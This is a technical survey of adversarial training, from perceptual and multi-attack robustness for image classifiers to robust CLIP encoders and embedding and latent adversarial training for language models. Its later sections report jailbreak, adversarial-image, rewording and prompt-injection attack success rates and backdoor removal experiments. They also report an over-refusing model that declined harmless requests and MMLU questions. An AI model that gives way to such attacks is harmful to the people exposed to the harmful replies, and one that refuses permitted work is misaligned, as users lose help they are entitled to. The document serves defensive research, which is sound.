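Kang and colleagues applied the maximum objective to pairs of attacks on ImageNet-100 and gained almost nothing. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best unforeseen-attack score from 50.7 to 50.9.

Training on other pairs of attacks did worse than training on a single attack. A network trained only on ℓ1 attacks scored 81 against ℓ1 and 54 against ℓ∞. Adding ℓ∞ attacks at a radius of 4 to its training lowered these scores to 72 and 51. An unavoidable conflict between the two kinds of robustness can't explain the drop, because the network trained only on ℓ1 scored higher against both attacks. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to Elastic training didn't help either. The best jointly trained network scored 65 against Elastic, while the best network trained on Elastic alone scored 91.

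### A ball in a learned distance

A list of sets still omits any attack that nobody put on it. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi try to cover all changes too small for people to notice. They use LPIPS, the network-based distance mentioned earlier. To compute it, one runs both images through a network, rescales the internal activations of each layer and joins them into a long list φ(x). The distance is then

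$$d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2 .$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the min-max objective and allows every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. This set includes small warps and colour changes as well as pixel noise, but it makes the inner problem harder. No simple clipping rule returns an image to the ball, because a network defines the ball's shape. Laidlaw and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty and maximise

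$$L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big).$$

With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, an image at distance 0.6 has a penalty of 1, so the attack goes that far only if doing so raises the loss by more than 1. The full version, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), tries several values of λ and then projects the result into the ball. The training version skips both steps, so PAT is nearly as fast as ordinary adversarial training, but the attack sometimes produces images outside the ball.

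The network that defines the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one, such as AlexNet. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2. PAT training did not use any of the first four attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
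| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four, maximum objective | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

PAT matched or beat training on all four attacks and took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, its union accuracy over five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training. But PAT gives much lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training does, and its AlexNet version loses over ten points of clean accuracy.

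### What perceptual training still assumes

The ball in LPIPS distance is also a set that the trainer specifies in advance, including its radius. It leaves out visible changes that keep the label, such as stickers. The trained models are not robust inside it either, since LPA cut the best accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

The distance depends on the activations of AlexNet, an ordinary network that can make mistakes. An invisible pixel change could shift those activations enough to fall outside the ball, while a noticeable change could leave them almost unaltered. In the Laidlaw team's human study, AlexNet's distances correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. But that correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it does not show that the distance is right for each image, least of all for images that an attacker designs to exploit it.

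The choice of test attacks also affects how well PAT appears to generalise. Croce and Hein tested models on eight other attacks, including patches, altered frames, fog and snow. A PAT model classified 8.0% of images correctly under all eight, while a model trained with E-AT on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks reached 15.9%. The two models had different architectures, which may explain part of the gap.

### The worst of 180 attacks

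*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. It scored each model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that same attack. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Since the ResNet-18's accuracy can't exceed 100%, even the model with the best worst-case score was at most 3.3% accurate under some attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

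This is a severe test, because one strong setting of one attack can ruin a model's score even if the model handles the other 179 well. Models did worst against attacks that move pixels. On the Elastic attack, the best model averaged 38.48.

Training on more norms did not always give a higher average score. A model trained on ℓ2 attacks alone, with a million generated images, scored 65.44, while one trained on three norms without extra data scored 63.54. Adding data to the three-norm model raised its score to 67.76. In separate experiments with PAT, extra data did not improve worst-case performance, and longer training reduced it. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones, the opposite of the usual result for a single norm. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 literature review, still ranks worst-case robustness to several attacks first among the field's open problems, three years after *MultiRobustBench*.

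### Updating the model as attacks appear

If no model withstands every attack, the operator can plan to repair the model as new attacks are discovered. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) study a goal called continual adaptive robustness. The operator sets a grace period and two limits on the worst-case loss over all known attacks. The looser limit applies during the grace period after each new attack is discovered, and the stricter one applies at all other times. For example, an operator who measures loss as the error rate might tolerate 60% errors under attack for a week after each discovery and 50% otherwise.

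Retraining from scratch each time a new attack is discovered may take longer than the grace period allows, and a model that never changes may fail to meet the stricter limit. Dai and colleagues therefore train for 100 epochs on the attacks known at the start, then fine-tune for 10 epochs each time another appears.

Fine-tuning on the new attack alone can greatly reduce earlier robustness. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned a strong ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 attacks, its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning on both attacks gave 58.3% ℓ1 accuracy and 54.3% ℓ∞ accuracy.

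Dai and colleagues add a penalty to both stages. Let h(x) be the model's class scores, and let d₁ and d₂ be the average greatest distances that two attacks can move those scores from their values on the original image. If the loss changes by at most M times any change in the scores, then, apart from a sampling error,

$$L_1-L_2\ \le\ M\,(d_1+d_2).$$

The bound holds because the scores under the two attacks can't be farther apart than the sum of their distances from the original scores. Unlike the earlier bound for unforeseen attacks, it does not require one set to contain the other. The penalty is

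$$\lambda\max_{x'\in C(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert_2,$$

where C(x) contains the versions of the image that the current training attack allows. It resembles the variation regularisation described earlier, which by the triangle inequality gives a penalty at most twice as large.

Before the new attack appears, the trainer can reduce only d₁, so the penalty helps in advance only if a model that is less sensitive to the old attack is also less sensitive to the new one. This was often true in experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. Dai and colleagues report a 5.48% gain in union accuracy over ℓ2, spatial and recolouring attacks compared with the same procedure without the penalty. In the first stage, replacing the optimised perturbation in the penalty with random noise saved computation and still helped. Fine-tuning required the optimised perturbation, which improved union accuracy by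 up to 7.85%.

### Choosing among the options

| Situation | Option | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One set describes what the attacker can do | One set | Spend the computation on data and model size, and test just outside the set |
| The trainer can generate several known attacks | A union | Use E-AT for norm balls and the maximum objective for other sets; test mixtures and gradient-free attacks |
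| The change must be hard to notice, but its type is unknown | A perceptual set | Compare clean accuracy with that of a norm-trained model; test with LPA and with visible patches |
| New attacks are likely, and the operator can replace the model | Planned updating | Set the grace period and error limits in advance, and keep old attacks in every update |

A trainer can combine these options by taking a public ℓ∞- or ℓ2-trained model, fine-tuning it for a union in a few epochs, and updating it again when a new attack appears. The starting model should already be robust to some type of perturbation, since Croce and Hein found that the same short fine-tuning of an ordinary network gave low clean accuracy and uncompetitive robustness.

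## Applying the method to vision-language and language models

Researchers also used fine-tuning to apply adversarial training to large pre-trained models. For images, the ℓ∞ ball carries over unchanged. Text has no equally natural perturbation set, so most methods use a ball around the model's internal representations of the text.

### Robust image encoders

CLIP is a pair of networks, trained on 400 million captioned images, that turn images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a matching text have embeddings that point in similar directions. To classify an image, the user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes. Models that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo,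 pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, so an attack on the encoder can affect all of them.

Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on labelled images in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Their method, TeCoA, uses the similarities between an attacked image and the class phrases as class scores and minimises the usual cross-entropy. It raised robust accuracy by an average of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original training used a radius of only 1/255 and two PGD steps.

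Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains on one fixed list of classes, which can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also constrains only the direction of an embedding, while LLaVA and similar models use its length too. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. With φ for the encoder being trained and φ₀ for the original, it minimises

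$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Fine-tuning trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unmodified image. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the image's similarity to any text then changes little. For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. Fine-tuning for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

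The table gives average accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets and LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures. The language model was not retrained.

| Image encoder (training radius) | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 66.9% | 21.8% |
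| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 68.3% | 30.5% |

At the same training radius, FARE keeps about seven points more zero-shot accuracy on unmodified images than TeCoA. TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it uses, with 44.3% against 33.3% at 4/255. The zero-shot tests used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the true figures may be lower.

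Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. All 150 attempts at 4/255 succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with either encoder trained at that radius. They also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 using the original encoder and 15 using FARE. With FARE and an unmodified image, it still complied with 13. A robust image encoder can limit how much an adversarial image increases compliance, but it does not fix the language model's failure to refuse harmful requests when the image is unmodified.

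In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE again had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on nearly every dataset, and the paper's new method had even higher clean accuracy on most.

### Why text has no natural ball

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace, delete or add a token, so PGD cannot take small steps in text. Trying every option is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens.

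The number of edits between two texts is a distance, but it is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Changing "now" to "not" in "the treatment is now safe" alters one letter and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 56.5% of one method's attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. The assumption that every text in the perturbation set has the same correct label as the original is therefore often false.

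Someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot writes the whole input, as a spammer does, so there is no original input that the attack must stay close to. Rando and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure.

*MixAT* (2025) distinguishes three possible perturbation sets for a prompt: its rewordings, the token sequences that someone could add to it, and a ball around its embeddings. The rewordings are probably closest to what people do, but nobody can list them all. PGD can directly search only the ball around the embeddings.

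### A robust text encoder for CLIP

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a perturbation set of real text and kept it very small. Their method, LEAF, applies the FARE objective to CLIP's text encoder and allows one changed character per caption. The change may not create a new English word, such as by turning "now" into "not". Without that rule, CLIP's accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, because training taught the encoder to ignore differences that change meaning.

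The table gives results for one size of CLIP on ImageNet pictures and on sorting news stories by topic.

| Robust encoders | Pictures, clean | Pictures, 2/255 | News, clean | News, one character changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

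Training with random character changes improved results on attacked news stories by 9.9 points, and training with changes found by searching for damaging ones improved them by 18.7. The group trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter the image and text together.

### A ball around word embeddings

A language model first looks up an embedding for each token, and these embeddings can change by any amount. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) therefore let the training attack add a vector δᵢ, with ℓ2 norm at most ε, to the embedding of every token in a harmful request.

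Each training example has a request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. Writing E(x) for the embeddings and f for the probability of a reply, the attack looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \log f(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta).$$

The trainer then minimises

$$-\log f(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\log f(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third uses ordinary requests x_u with helpful replies y_u, because earlier work found that models trained without them refuse everything. This method is called CAT. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples, since its loss discourages the model from moving far from the original.

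The radius was between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average size of a token embedding, depending on the model and method, though some values differ between the paper's text and tables. The attack took ten steps. CAPO needed about 553,000 forward and backward passes in total and CAT 234,000. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for attacks made of real tokens, needed 166 million, about 300 times as many as CAPO.

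Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models with 40 harmful requests, using attacks made of real text. The last two columns give the share of these attacks that succeeded. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Optimised text | Rewording by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
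| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% | 0% | 60% (40% in the text) |

With only 40 requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

The column of harmless requests matters because a model that refuses everything looks safe when tested only on harmful ones. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began "Could you please", and the same polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests, so it had partly learned to refuse based on how a request was worded. Ordinary benchmarks missed this because they usually leave out chat formatting. With chat formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. A Zephyr model trained with embedding attacks, the newer method, refused fewer but still refused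 217.

### A ball around internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. If f now stands for the layers up to a chosen point and g for the rest, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained Llama-2-7B with perturbations to the activations at layer 4 of 32 and compared the results with training on embedding perturbations. They did not assume that a real attacker could reach these activations. They reasoned that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small perturbation there may trigger a failure even if nobody has found an input that causes it.

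Latent training did better at removing backdoors from the language model on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of either method strengthened the backdoors. Casper and colleagues did not test attempts to get around refusals, and they found the perturbation radius hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an attack that pushes the activations towards a particular harmful reply, a kind of target Xhonneux and colleagues had also used. The attack acts at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate ℓ2 limit at each. They combined this attack with embedding attacks and compared the result with ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B.

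| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Harmful replies, average of six tests | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmful replies, worst of six tests | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |

The combined method took nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many in the group's experiments on Llama-2. The Llama-3 comparison has no run with embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks contributed. The absolute success rates depend heavily on the automatic grader. For one attack on the original model, one grader counted 8.9% of attempts as successes and another counted 54.0%.

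No standard radius has emerged. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplements the method with an ℓ2 radius of 6.0 and 16 steps, while *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports little further benefit beyond a radius of 1. These radii are hard to compare because activations differ in scale between models and layers.

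### Whether the ball covers text attacks

Both methods rely on the assumption that resisting small changes to embeddings or activations also protects against text that people can type. The embedding ball contains almost no such text, so any protection against text attacks must come from generalisation beyond the ball. If two unrelated tokens have perpendicular embeddings of average size, the distance between them is 1.41 times that size, roughly 5 to 28 times the radii that Xhonneux and colleagues used. Attacks that add tokens fall outside the ball altogether because they change the length of the input.

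A norm ball around a model's activations also contains points that no input could produce. Sheshadri and colleagues call an ordinary norm ball "arguably unnatural" because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In their experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, rescaling the ball to account for this made the model forget less but keep more of its general ability. Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between ordinary and rescaled distances.

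Training against embedding attacks gives some robustness to text attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, a small Google model, with embedding attacks, the success rate of optimised text attacks fell from 70% to 17.5%. Training with a similar loss but no attack lowered it by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations accounted for most of the drop. Across variants of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under text attacks, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only about four models.

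Latent training also gave some protection against inputs that the trainer had never seen. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to five models with backdoors, without knowing the triggers. In one model, a safety score for replies to triggered prompts rose from −7.0 to −1.3 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.8 when the training included latent attacks. The trainer still had to know roughly what kind of behaviour to remove.

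*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the transfer. The paper studies a simplified model, a linear transformer that learns from examples in its prompt, and derives an upper bound on its error under input attacks. The bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows. Real language models are not linear, but a training method based on the analysis was tested on six of them.

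The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from reworded requests. CAT barely protected Mistral-7B against them, although it worked well against optimised text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarially trained models still fail when someone simply rephrases or translates a request.

*SecPO* (2026) found no advantage in training with embedding attacks for another problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model processes. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B trained on a fixed collection of text attacks, and 2.2% to 7.0% of the time against six versions trained with embedding attacks. These embedding attacks optimised ten extra embeddings instead of searching a small ball around existing words, so the result does not directly test the method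 of Xhonneux and colleagues.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on which layers are perturbed. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, perturbing layers 8 to 16 reduced successful attacks far more than perturbing the embeddings alone.

Recent methods address this by adding real text. *MixAT* combines embedding attacks with some text attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its running time as comparable to that of CAT and CAPO. Hu and colleagues argue that the main problem is the training prompts, which cover too little of what people write. They use a diffusion language model to generate more varied prompts and replies, apply embedding attacks to those, and report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. This resembles the use of generated images in CIFAR-10 training,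 except that the new prompts must also supply the rewordings that the ball leaves out.
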